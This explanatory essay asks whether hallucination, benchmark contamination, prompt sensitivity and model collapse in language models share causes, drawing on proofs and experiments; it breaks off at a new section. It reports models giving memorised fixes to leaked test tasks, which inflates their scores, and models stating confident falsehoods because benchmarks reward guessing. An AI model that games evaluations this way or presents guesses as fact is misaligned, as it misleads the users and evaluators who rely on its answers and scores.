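# Do Different Failures of Language Models Have Common Causes?

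## The four failures and what a common cause would mean

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could follow, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The text a user types in is called the prompt.

Developers build these models in two stages. In pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and predicts each word from the words before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the actual next word. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The penalty is calculated the same way whether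 the text is true or false.

The next stage is post-training, in which developers train the pretrained model, or base model, further on sample conversations and on ratings of its own answers, until it follows instructions like an assistant instead of just continuing the text. They measure the result on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers.

Models built this way state falsehoods, score too well on tests that were in their training data, change their answers when someone rewords a question, and can degrade when trained on text that other models wrote. Each failure has its own literature. If some of them share a cause, work on that cause could help with several failures at once, but if they don't, searching for one wastes effort that could go into four separate repairs.

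### The four failures

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

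The model should have abstained, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the paper, points out that a model can abstain whenever it is uncertain, however little it knows, so hallucination is avoidable in principle. But most benchmarks reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has the higher expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

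Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model assigns to statements match how often such statements are true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. Calibration does not require knowledge of the answer. A model with no information about a person would be perfectly calibrated about that person's birthday if it gave each of 365 dates an equal probability. If it then stated one of those dates as fact, it would almost certainly be hallucinating.

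Researchers define "hallucination" differently. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reserves the word for confident, plausible falsehoods. But only 35% of recent papers on hallucination define it as confident incorrectness, according to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026). Two studies may therefore count different kinds of answers as hallucinations.

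Benchmark contamination is the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real repairs to open-source software, is a well-documented case. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes probing three models for traces of the tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the same code change that human programmers had made when given a task's number and a snippet of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both the description and the fix from the task's number alone.

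Those responses show memorisation, meaning that the model has stored particular training text rather than learned a rule that covers new cases. Contamination can occur with little memorisation. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) distinguishes whether a model was exposed to a test item from how much the exposure changed its score. Singh wrote 2,048 new coding tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out the right one from the task itself. One copy of a model was trained on the answers to half the tasks and a second copy on the answers to the other half, so every task had an exposed score and an unexposed one. Exposure added between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points to a baseline near 25%, which is chance, even though each training record was repeated 32 times. The size of the gain depends on training settings that Singh chose, but the result shows that exposure to a test item does not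 guarantee a right answer to it.

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answers or scores when a prompt is reworded or reformatted but keeps its meaning. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a school arithmetic problem about the total thickness of four books, two of which are described by comparison with the others. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, answered correctly in the original wording and when the question was "Would you be so kind as to calculate...". But when the problem was split into smaller questions, Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information.

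On 500 such problems, Phi-4 scored 93.4% with the published wordings. Its score falls to 38.2% if a problem counts only when the model solves every version of it, and rises to 99.2% if one solved version is enough. The stricter standard is harsh, since problems in the study had about 20 rewordings on average and one wrong answer fails the whole problem. Rewording also turns some wrong answers into right ones, which is why 99.2% is higher than the original score.

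Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety in models trained over successive generations on text written by models, called synthetic data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process for nine generations. Rare material disappears first, and later the output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original data. Nature Asia reported that in one test, given a text about medieval architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits.

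"Model collapse" is an even looser term than "hallucination". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of it. One counts any rise in error compared with training on real data, while another requires error to grow without limit. Two research teams looked at the same graph, in which error doubled and then levelled off, and disagreed about whether the models had collapsed. A third definition is the appearance of "hallucinated data", meaning output that the real data would never contain. This links hallucination to model collapse by definition, before any experiment.

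The four failures are different kinds of thing. Hallucination and prompt sensitivity are behaviours that a researcher can observe by questioning a single finished model. Contamination is a fact about training data. It inflates test scores, and *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) defines that inflation relative to an ideal "clean" model, identical except that its training data included none of the test. Nobody has such a model for commercial systems, so outsiders must estimate the inflation. Model collapse is a process that can only be seen over at least two generations of models. Asking whether contamination goes together with hallucination is therefore meaningless until someone specifies how to measure each. Hallucination could be measured by the error rate on new questions, for example, and contamination by the gap between scores on old and new tests.

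### Five ways two failures can be related

Two or more failures have a common cause if changing one factor changes all of them and none of them produces another. The rarity of a fact in the training data may be a common cause of hallucination and model collapse. A model has to guess at rare facts, which can lead to hallucination, and text sampled from the model tends to omit them, which can contribute to model collapse. A common cause can also reduce one failure while making another worse. Repeating a text more often in training could reduce false statements about the facts in it but, if the text is a test question, inflate the model's score on that test.

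Alternatively, one failure may produce the other. Base models copy errors from their training text, as Kalai and colleagues note, so false statements in synthetic data can pass from one generation of models to the next. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, describe a similar process for lost variety, in which models that give narrow, stereotyped answers produce narrow training data and the next generation narrows further. Contamination might also produce prompt sensitivity. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, suggest that a model may handle prompts close to its training examples but do worse when those prompts change slightly. Singh's results count against the simplest version of that idea, because the gain from exposure was almost as large on paraphrased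 tasks as on the original ones (both averaged 6.3 points) and shrank only to about 4 points when the structure of the task changed.

One failure can hide another without causing it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) argues that contaminated scores make a model look accurate and so encourage people to deploy it on new tasks, where it hallucinates. On this account, contamination misleads the people who rely on the score but doesn't change the model's tendency to hallucinate.

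Two otherwise unconnected failures could vary together because both depend on a model's general capability. Thakur and colleagues tested eight models on three benchmarks and measured the share of problems that models got wrong only after rewording, minus the share they got right only after rewording. This difference had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on the original wording. Some of that correlation is arithmetic, because a model can lose only answers it had right and gain only answers it had wrong. Still, anything else that follows accuracy will also correlate with this measure, so such correlations need to be interpreted with caution. Greater capability can also reduce one failure while worsening another. Larger models memorise more text word for word, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), so a larger model might know more facts and hallucinate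 less, but gain more from a leaked test.

Faulty measurement can make two failures look linked when they aren't. Razavi and colleagues give the example of a model that could name the city where the Blue and White Niles meet. When asked at which "geographical location" they meet, the model answered "Sudan's confluence", and the researchers marked this wrong because the reference answer is Khartoum. But the reworded question doesn't ask for a city, and the answer is more clumsy than false. This one debatable mark counts as both an error and a case of prompt sensitivity. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies to rigid grading.

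Coding tests have the same problem. OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model could not solve reliably, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A model that remembers the original fix can supply the name, while a model that solves the problem without having seen the fix may fail. The flaw lowers the scores of uncontaminated models and increases the advantage of contamination. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks are broken.

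Finally, two failures may share only a description. Hu and colleagues classify confident falsehoods, uniform answers and needless refusals as miscalibration, and call their framework "diagnostic rather than causal". Later in the same paper, however, they call the model's poor grasp of its own uncertainty a "root", which is a causal claim and needs causal evidence. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) similarly groups cases of a single failure, defining every hallucination as inaccurate modelling of some reference world. Shared descriptions like these can suggest good experiments but can't replace their results.

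The five relations make different predictions:

| Relation | Across models | When the training data change | One remedy for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | The failures correlate, even among equally strong models, if those models differ in the shared factor | Changing the shared factor moves both, even when nothing can pass from one failure to the other | Yes, if it acts on the shared factor |
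| One failure produces the other | The failures correlate, though the second may have other sources | Adding the first brings on the second; adding the second leaves the first alone | Only a remedy for the first |
| General capability | The correlation fades among equally strong models | Data that strengthen the model overall move both; narrow changes need not | Only a stronger model, and it may worsen one of them |
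| Flaw of measurement | The correlation fades under a sound grader | Apparent changes fade under a sound grader | Better grading lowers both figures and leaves the model as it was |
| Shared description only | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |

A correlation across models is weak evidence of which relation holds, because four of the five can produce one. Experiments that change only the training data distinguish the relations much better. Evidence from remedies falls in between, because a successful remedy often changes several things at once.

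### The case for separate problems

The opposing hypothesis is that the four failures have little in common except that they occur in language models, because each arises differently. Contamination happens during data collection, when a web crawler copies a benchmark that somebody posted online. Model collapse also depends on data, but on how much synthetic text developers use and whether they keep the human text. Hallucination starts in pretraining, with facts the model could not learn, and persists because graders reward guessing. Prompt sensitivity appears only when someone prompts the model. Even one failure can have several causes. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) groups the sources of hallucination into three domains: the model's training and design, its training data, and the context at the time of use.

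The failures also have different remedies. OpenAI dealt with contamination by changing benchmarks, which did not change the models. For model collapse, researchers would all adjust the mixture of human and synthetic data, but they disagree about the quantities. Shumailov and colleagues saw only minor degradation when they kept a random 10% of the original data at each generation. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small fixed shares of human data do not stop collapse, but that sufficient human data can. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can trigger it. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that many alarming results assume developers discard all earlier data after each round, which they consider unrealistic. Adjusting the data mixture would not teach a model to say "I don't know" when someone asks for an obscure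 birthday.

There is also some evidence that a model can have one of these failures without another. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four models on increasingly severe changes to their prompts. All four stayed fairly stable when the changes preserved meaning, but all four failed on questions built on an impossible premise, where the right response is to reject the question. The strongest reasoning model, OpenAI's o4-mini, did no better on these questions than the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Four models is a small sample, but their low prompt sensitivity evidently did not keep them from answering unanswerable questions.

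*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* divides hallucination into two problems. It calls a false answer a semantic illusion if some rewording of the question corrects it, and a confabulation if none does. It predicts that low-effort changes at the time of use should fix illusions, while confabulations need new knowledge. This division complicates the view that the failures are entirely separate, since every semantic illusion is a case of both hallucination and prompt sensitivity.

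The argument from stages also has a gap. Knowing the stage at which a failure enters does not tell us what causes it. For example, how often a fact appears in the training text is fixed at data collection but can still affect what the model says years later. A remedy that helps only one failure does not rule out a common cause either, because a patch applied downstream of that cause would have the same narrow effect. A better test of the separate-problems hypothesis is its riskier prediction that when experimenters change one suspected factor at a time, only one of the four failures will change.

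## Mathematical results that link the failures

A proof can show that one factor is enough to cause two failures under stated conditions, but it cannot explain why a particular chatbot gave a wrong answer. The strongest mathematical case is for the rarity of facts in the training text, which may cause both hallucination and model collapse.

### The singleton bound

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a calibrated model must state falsehoods at a certain minimum rate even if its training text contains no errors. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which cannot be worked out from a rule. One of their examples is that a woman named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. The theorem sets no minimum rate for errors about statements like 572 < 120,523, which anyone who has learned how numbers work can check.

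The proof begins with a general question about sampling. Suppose the training text consists of n true statements drawn at random from a much larger population. The missing mass is the probability that the next statement drawn is not in the sample. Nobody can measure it directly without a list of the missing statements, but statisticians can estimate it from the sample itself. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of statements that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by n.

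The estimate works because a singleton is a statement that appears nowhere else in the sample. The singleton share is therefore the share of sampled statements that would be new to someone who had read all the others. A statement with probability p is absent from n draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected missing mass. It adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected singleton share. For rare statements the extra factor of 1 − p is almost 1, and the two expected totals differ by at most 1/n. In the supplement to their later paper, Kalai and colleagues also give a high-probability error bound for individual samples. With a million draws, the estimate falls within about 0.006 of the true missing mass at least 99% of the time.

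Calibration leads a model to make false statements when facts are missing from its training text. Kalai and Vempala apply calibration to whole statements instead of tokens. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for every group of statements to which it assigns the same probability, the group's total probability under the model matches its total probability in real text. The true statements missing from the training text have a combined probability in real text equal to the missing mass. The model cannot distinguish them from false statements that are also missing, so it has to treat both alike. Because plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. The model could instead assign it to facts it has already seen, but it would then be miscalibrated because it would repeat them more often than real text does.

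The resulting bound holds with at least 99% probability over the choice of training text:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ plausible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n

The hallucination rate here is the probability that a statement the model generates without a prompt is false. Miscalibration is the share of the model's probability, from 0 to 1, that would have to move for the groups to match real text.

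Suppose the training text has a million sampled statements and 200,000 of them are singletons, a share of 0.2. Subtracting a miscalibration of 0.05 from this share gives a minimum rate of false statements of about 0.15. The sample-size term lowers the minimum by another 0.007, and if there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact, the remaining term lowers it by only 0.0003. The result is about 0.143, so at least about one in seven generated statements must be false. With perfect calibration, the minimum would be about 0.19. With a miscalibration of 0.2, the bound would no longer guarantee any false statements.

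The number of singletons matters because it indicates how many other facts the sample missed. The singletons themselves are not the statements that the model gets wrong, since a model that has memorized its training data could reproduce all 200,000 correctly.

No general argument could raise this lower bound by much, because Kalai and Vempala construct a calibrated generator whose hallucination rate is close to it. The generator memorises every statement in the training text, repeats those most of the time, and otherwise picks at random from all the statements it has not seen. It would be useless as a language model, but its hallucination rate never exceeds the singleton share.

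Each kind of fact has its own singleton share and therefore its own lower bound. An account of someone's lunch may well appear only once. Titles of publications usually appear many times, on authors' web pages and in indexes, so the bound does not explain why models invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible reason. Collecting more text does not necessarily lower the bound for the rarest kinds of fact, because in many natural collections the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows.

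### The 2025 generalisation

The 2024 bound is weak for facts such as birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the term for facts and falsehoods is 300/364, or 0.82, which is large enough to cancel the lower bound. The bound also leaves out prompts and the option of abstaining. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues addressed all three problems by comparing generation with the easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones.

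The task uses a test set in which half the statements are valid, drawn from the same distribution as the training text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier. Call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. The theorem is then:

generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

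V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a mild measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in real text.

The classifier can go wrong in two ways. It may accept an error, which happens only if the model gives that error a probability above 1/E. Each error makes up 1/(2E) of the test set, so an accepted error adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the misclassification rate. The classifier may also reject valid statements because the model gives them too little probability. If these statements make up 20% of real text, and so 10% of the test set, a calibrated model must also give about 20% of its probability to statements below the threshold. Valid statements account for very little of that 20%, at most 1/E each, so the rest goes to errors,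 and the generation error rate is again about twice the misclassification rate.

No classifier can be right more than half the time on arbitrary facts that the training text lacks, so the misclassification rate is at least about half the missing mass. Doubling it gives the singleton bound again, now with prompts. For birthdays, the troublesome term falls from 0.82 to 2/364, or about 0.005, but the allowance for sample size is larger than before. With a million training examples the allowance is 0.118, so if 20% are singletons and δ is 0.05, the bound is under 0.03. With a billion examples the allowance shrinks to 0.005 and the bound returns to about 0.14.

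The new theorem also permits any number of abstentions in the training text. They don't prevent a calibrated model from making errors, because it abstains only as often as the text does. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question whose answer it had not seen would make no errors, but it would give abstentions more probability than real text does, by exactly the missing mass. In the running example, its δ would be 0.2 and the floor on its error rate would fall to zero.

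Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling that probability down would lower the training penalty, so a model at a minimum of the penalty has no such excess. Post-training has other objectives. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers, and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues therefore regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models. They note that another kind of system could avoid it by answering only from a database and a calculator, and returning "I don't know" to everything else.

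A classifier can fail because it cannot represent the pattern it needs, as well as because a fact is rare. Trigram models, an older type of language model, predict each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so it cannot choose between "her mind" and "his mind". Kalai and colleagues prove that it must get at least half of such prompts wrong, however often the sentences appear in training.

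### Limited memory

The singleton bound depends on facts missing from the training text. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) instead assumes a closed world, in which the training text contains every true fact and everything else counts as false. The missing mass is then zero, and so is the lower bound it sets. The model has to give each claim a confidence between 0 and 1. Its only constraint is limited memory for a list of facts so random that no rule can shorten it.

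Programmers face the same problem when they need a compact record of a large set. One solution is the Bloom filter, introduced in 1970, which is a row of bits that all start at 0. To store an item, a program sets a few bits to 1, at positions computed from the item itself. To check an item, the program computes its positions and accepts it if every bit there is 1. Stored items always pass. Other items usually fail, but one will pass if the stored items happen to have set all its bits to 1. More memory makes these false positives rarer. Any filter that never misses a stored item and wrongly accepts a share q of the others needs at least log₂(1/q) bits per stored item.

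Guo and Li prove that, under a logarithmic penalty like the one in pretraining, a model with limited memory does best by behaving much like a Bloom filter. The best model gives the same high confidence to every fact and to a share of the false claims, and zero confidence to all other false claims. This share depends only on the memory available per fact and halves with each added bit, from one in four at two bits to about one in a thousand at ten.

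The best strategy includes confident mistakes, despite their severe penalty, rather than marking doubtful claims with a confidence of 0.5. The model needs memory only to separate the facts' score from the scores of false claims, and the amount depends on how many false claims share the facts' score. Raising any other false claim from 0 to 0.5 would therefore increase the penalty without saving memory.

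This result means that an ideal model of this kind could not use its confidence to decide when to say "I don't know", because any confidence threshold that accepts the facts also accepts the false claims with the same score. A model may reduce false positives by also rejecting some facts, but in a very large universe of claims, no fixed amount of memory per fact can eliminate false positives unless the model rejects everything.

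Guo and Li tested the prediction by training small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Storing such a list exactly takes about 58 bits per string. The networks had roughly 0.5 to 2 parameters per string and stored about two bits in each parameter. As predicted, some strings that were not on the list scored as high as those that were. The networks used only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. Guo and Li then further trained an existing language model, Qwen3.5-2B, on random identification numbers and real book numbers. It used 14 to 22% more information than the minimum. Its earlier training helped it learn faster than a network starting from scratch, but did not noticeably improve the trade-off between information and errors.

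These experiments test the theorem well but are very different from ordinary pretraining. The networks were trained on claims labelled true or false and had to classify each one, whereas web text has no such labels. The quantity q is the share of all false claims that a model would accept. This can differ greatly from the hallucination rate discussed earlier, which is the share of a model's own statements that are false.

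Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, extend the memory argument to a world that has rules as well as arbitrary facts. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a rule yields the further fact that Carol is Alice's grandmother. The researchers divide the information that a model retains about its training data into the rules, the arbitrary facts, and a record of which examples happened to be in the data. For a model that recalls all n arbitrary facts, they prove:

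total information ≥ rules + record of examples + n × ln(1/q)

If the total is fixed, using more of it for rules or the record raises the lowest q the model can reach. So at a fixed model size, more rules should lead to more false positives on arbitrary facts. Xu and colleagues tested transformers trained on invented relationships governed by 16, 256 or 6,400 rules, with the number of facts held constant. False positives rose with the number of rules, and the effect was smaller in larger models.

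The choice of threshold for accepting a claim weakens this result. The threshold was the lowest score that the model gave to any true fact, including facts derived from rules. If more rules only made the derived facts harder, the threshold would drop and admit more falsehoods, even if the model's memory for arbitrary facts were intact.

The memory argument also applies to benchmark contamination, because a model that does better on leaked questions than on comparable new ones must retain some record of the leaked ones. In principle, the memory used for that record is unavailable for facts. But the theorem guarantees only a tiny effect. If half of the candidate examples were in the training data, a gap of 10 percentage points implies a record of at least 0.007 bits per training example. With as many training examples as arbitrary facts, that raises the lower bound on q by about half of one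 per cent of its value. The actual effect could be larger, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

### Model collapse as repeated sampling

Missing facts matter more when a sample is the next model's only training data. If 1,000 facts each make up one thousandth of real text, a random sample of 1,000 statements omits any given fact with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Suppose a model copies the frequencies in that sample exactly, a second model does the same with 1,000 statements generated by the first, and so on. Once a fact is missing from one sample, every later model gives it probability zero.

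The losses compound, but each generation after the first loses less than 37% of the remaining facts. A fact that survives the first sample appears in it 1.6 times on average, which makes it more likely to survive the next. If a fact has k copies in one sample, the probability that it is absent from the next is about e⁻ᵏ. Averaging over k shows that if x is the probability that a fact has disappeared by one generation, the probability that it has disappeared by the next is eˣ⁻¹. Starting from x = 0, this gives 37%, 53%, 63% and so on.

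Fresh real data let lost facts return. The table gives the expected number of facts present in each sample, first when a model writes all 1,000 statements in every later sample, and then when 100 of those statements are new draws from real text.

| Sample | Model-written text only | With 10% fresh real text |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (all real) | 630 | 630 |
| 2nd | 470 | 500 |
| 3rd | 370 | 440 |
| 5th | 270 | 380 |
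| 10th | 160 | 340 |
| Long run | 1 | 330 |

Without fresh text, only one fact eventually remains. Adding fresh text gives each lost fact a nearly 10% chance of returning in each generation, and losses and returns balance when about 330 facts remain. If developers instead keep every earlier statement and add 1,000 model-written ones each generation, no fact in the first real sample can disappear. About 630 facts then remain, and the other 370 stay missing because the first sample didn't include them.

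Some measures of variety barely change despite the loss, such as the chance that two statements drawn at random from a model express different facts. The two draws trace back to the same sampled statement with probability 1/n, so this chance falls by only a fraction 1/n per generation. After ten generations it has fallen by about 1%, while 84% of the facts have disappeared. A researcher who judged the models by a handful of typical outputs could easily miss the loss.

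Shumailov and colleagues made the sampling argument in the paper that introduced the term model collapse. They treated the generations as a Markov chain, a process in which each state depends only on the one before it, and showed that the chain ends with a single item repeated for ever. They also proved that when the data follow a bell curve, its spread shrinks to zero. They identified two other sources of error, which are a model's inability to represent the true distribution and imperfect training. These two can add false material as well as remove true material.

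### Valid output and full coverage

A model that only repeats its training text avoids falsehoods but lacks variety. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that, in a wide range of cases, no amount of data removes this trade-off. The paper defines a language as an infinite set of valid strings that belongs to a known list of candidate sets. A learner receives valid strings drawn at random and must become a generator that produces only valid new strings (validity, which the paper calls consistency) and can eventually produce all of them (breadth).

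For example, suppose the valid strings are either all the whole numbers or all of them except one, and the learner does not know which. After any number of examples, infinitely many numbers have not appeared, and the learner cannot tell whether a missing number is invalid or has just not come up yet. A cautious learner could never produce the smallest number it has not seen. If there is an invalid number, it will eventually become the smallest unseen one, and the learner will make no errors after that. But if every number is valid, this learner will always leave out a valid one.

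The theorem covers every list of candidates from which no learner could eventually identify the true set from examples alone, which includes most lists of interest. It applies to any generator that produces text one token at a time, including current language models. A generator can always learn to produce valid output if it doesn't need breadth, and its chance of error can fall exponentially as it sees more examples.

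The conflict disappears if the learner also receives invalid strings labelled as invalid. In the whole-number example, a label would settle whether an absent number is valid. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback in post-training can provide such labels, so the theorem gives a reason to expect some remedies to reduce falsehoods without narrowing the range of outputs.

A model fails the validity requirement if it has any chance of producing a false string, even one in a trillion, and it fails the breadth requirement if it omits a single valid string. Unlike the singleton bound, this theorem does not give a numerical bound on the hallucination rate.

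Kalavasis and colleagues call a lack of breadth "mode collapse", a term from earlier research on image generators. It is easy to confuse with model collapse, which takes at least two generations of models. Mode collapse is a gap in the output of one model, which may have trained entirely on human text. A second model trained on that output would inherit the gap, but the theorem covers only one model.

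### Where the link holds and where it breaks

In the idealised world of these proofs, rarity meets the definition of a common cause of hallucination and model collapse. In the example of 1,000 equally common facts, about 370 of the 1,000 sampled statements are singletons, so the missing mass is about 0.37. The calibrated generator that Kalai and Vempala construct would then produce unseen statements 37% of the time, and if there are a million falsehoods for every fact, almost all of these would be false. The missing facts are also among the unseen statements, but each has a probability below one in a billion, so the output used to train a second model would almost certainly contain none of them. Drawing 5,000 real statements instead of 1,000 cuts the missing mass to under 1%, which reduces both failures. The gap in the first sample produces both failures, so neither has to cause the other.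 Hallucination can also contribute to collapse directly, since more than a third of the second model's training text would be false.

The same generator would score perfectly on any leaked test question, because it memorises everything in its training data, but it could only guess at facts that were not there. Real models memorise much less reliably, as the small gains in Singh's experiment show.

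The proofs do not combine into one theory, since they rest on different assumptions:

| Result | Does training include every fact? | What else must hold? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton bound | No | The model is calibrated | A minimum rate of false statements |
| Limited-memory theorem | Yes | Memory per fact is limited | Confidence in some false claims |
| Repeated sampling | No | Each model copies its sample, with no return to real data | Permanent loss of facts |
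| Validity and breadth | Never, since valid strings are infinite | Examples alone cannot identify the language | False output or gaps |

A model that only copies its sample, as in the third row, is miscalibrated by exactly the missing mass, so the singleton bound gives no minimum error rate for it. A real model can be affected by both missing facts and limited memory, and none of these theorems gives their combined effect.

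Deployed assistants break the assumptions in several ways. Post-training disturbs calibration, and nobody can simply insert a real model's miscalibration into the singleton bound. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their statement-level version of calibration is impractical to compute for many models, and the evidence from GPT-4 comes from multiple-choice questions with four options. Abstentions are also more common in assistants' answers than in web text. The 2024 bound leaves this out, and the 2025 version treats it as miscalibration. An assistant that looks answers up in a database can avoid both missing facts and limited memory.

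Few real facts are completely arbitrary. You can often guess someone's nationality and century from their name, and a person with regular habits eats predictable lunches. Kalai and Vempala accept that a model could learn such patterns and hallucinate less. Facts also overlap, since anyone who knows that Alexa Wilkins ate a sandwich at a restaurant also knows that she has been there. The sampling derivation is also simplified, because real models generalise beyond their samples instead of copying them.

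None of the theorems covers prompt sensitivity. The 2024 bound does not include prompts, and its measure of calibration adds together all the wordings of a statement, so it cannot reflect whether a model's answers vary with the wording. The version by Kalai and colleagues includes prompts, but for arbitrary facts it draws the correct answer to each prompt independently, so two wordings of one question would count as two questions with unrelated answers.

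A connection between false and unstable answers is still plausible. A model that has no information about a birthday, and picks a random date for each wording of the question, will give the same date for two wordings only once in 365 times. Its lack of information would make its answers both false and unstable. But another model could give the same wrong date for every wording and have the same hallucination rate, so only measurement can show whether false and unstable answers occur on the same questions.

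## Proposals to describe the failures as one

The theorems about missing facts and limited memory do not cover prompt sensitivity and barely cover contamination. Other researchers have tried to cover more failures with a single description instead of a proof. They describe the failures as miscalibration, as an inaccurate picture of the world, or as frequent patterns from training overriding the prompt. Experimenters can directly change only the frequent patterns, by editing the training text.

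### Miscalibration

In November 2026, Hu and colleagues argued that many failures usually studied separately are forms of miscalibration. For any failure, they ask what distribution the model produces and what distribution it should match, where a distribution is a set of possible outputs with a probability for each. They distinguish four types:

| Type | What the model produces | What it should match | Example |
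|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Sampled outcomes | A distribution specified in the prompt | Asked for a random number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o may say 7 over 60% of the time |
| Semantic | Confidence in a claim | How often such claims are correct | A model confidently counts two Rs in "strawberry" |
| Distributional | The spread of its answers over valid outputs | A reference distribution, such as the range of human answers | Stories about Black characters repeat the same few slang words |
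| Metacognitive | An estimate of its own competence, or of an action's value | Actual success or usefulness | A model spends nearly 1,000 tokens on 2 + 3 |

Probabilistic and distributional miscalibration differ in where the target comes from. If a prompt describes a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the target is in the prompt. Models can repeat the 70% when asked, but their simulated tosses don't match it. A request for a short story doesn't include a target, so a researcher has to estimate one, for example from human writing. Semantic and metacognitive miscalibration can occur separately. A model might correctly express low confidence in a medical diagnosis but still give the diagnosis when asking for another test would be more useful.

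Hallucination fits the semantic type of miscalibration if the model is confident, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that calibration would not eliminate errors. In Kalai and Vempala's theorem, calibration instead means matching how often statements occur in real text, and the model hallucinates because it does this. Since reducing one kind of miscalibration may increase another, an experimenter could not treat miscalibration as a single quantity to reduce.

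*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) argues for including prompt sensitivity. If two wordings of a question produce different distributions of answers, a model's uncertainty about one wording is a poor estimate of its uncertainty about the question. The researchers sampled answers across paraphrases, which improved calibration without reducing accuracy. This is evidence that prompt sensitivity contributes to miscalibration, but not that miscalibration causes prompt sensitivity.

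Model collapse looks like distributional miscalibration passed from one generation to the next. Hu and colleagues want developers to fix calibration in the models that generate the training data. They see other tricks as stopgaps, such as asking a model to write in the voices of many different people. But better calibration would not be enough, because even a perfectly calibrated model passes on only the facts that happen to appear in its sampled output.

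Contamination hardly fits the description of a metacognitive failure. A model that has memorised a test question gives very high probability to the correct continuation, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* describes a detection method that looks for such "peaked" outputs. But a model that is confident and right is well calibrated on that question, so a leaked test could even improve its measured calibration. The mismatch is between the test score and the ability people infer from it. Contamination could be called metacognitive if it led the model to overestimate its ability on new questions, but showing that it does would need separate evidence.

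Some evidence suggests that overconfidence does not depend on contamination. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of 11 models on 751 questions that memorised actuarial data could help them answer. The researchers searched the models' written reasoning for signs of such data and kept the 4,188 of 8,261 responses that showed none. The models were still overconfident in those responses. However, the search would miss memorisation that a model never mentioned, so some contaminated answers may have remained.

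### An inaccurate picture of the world

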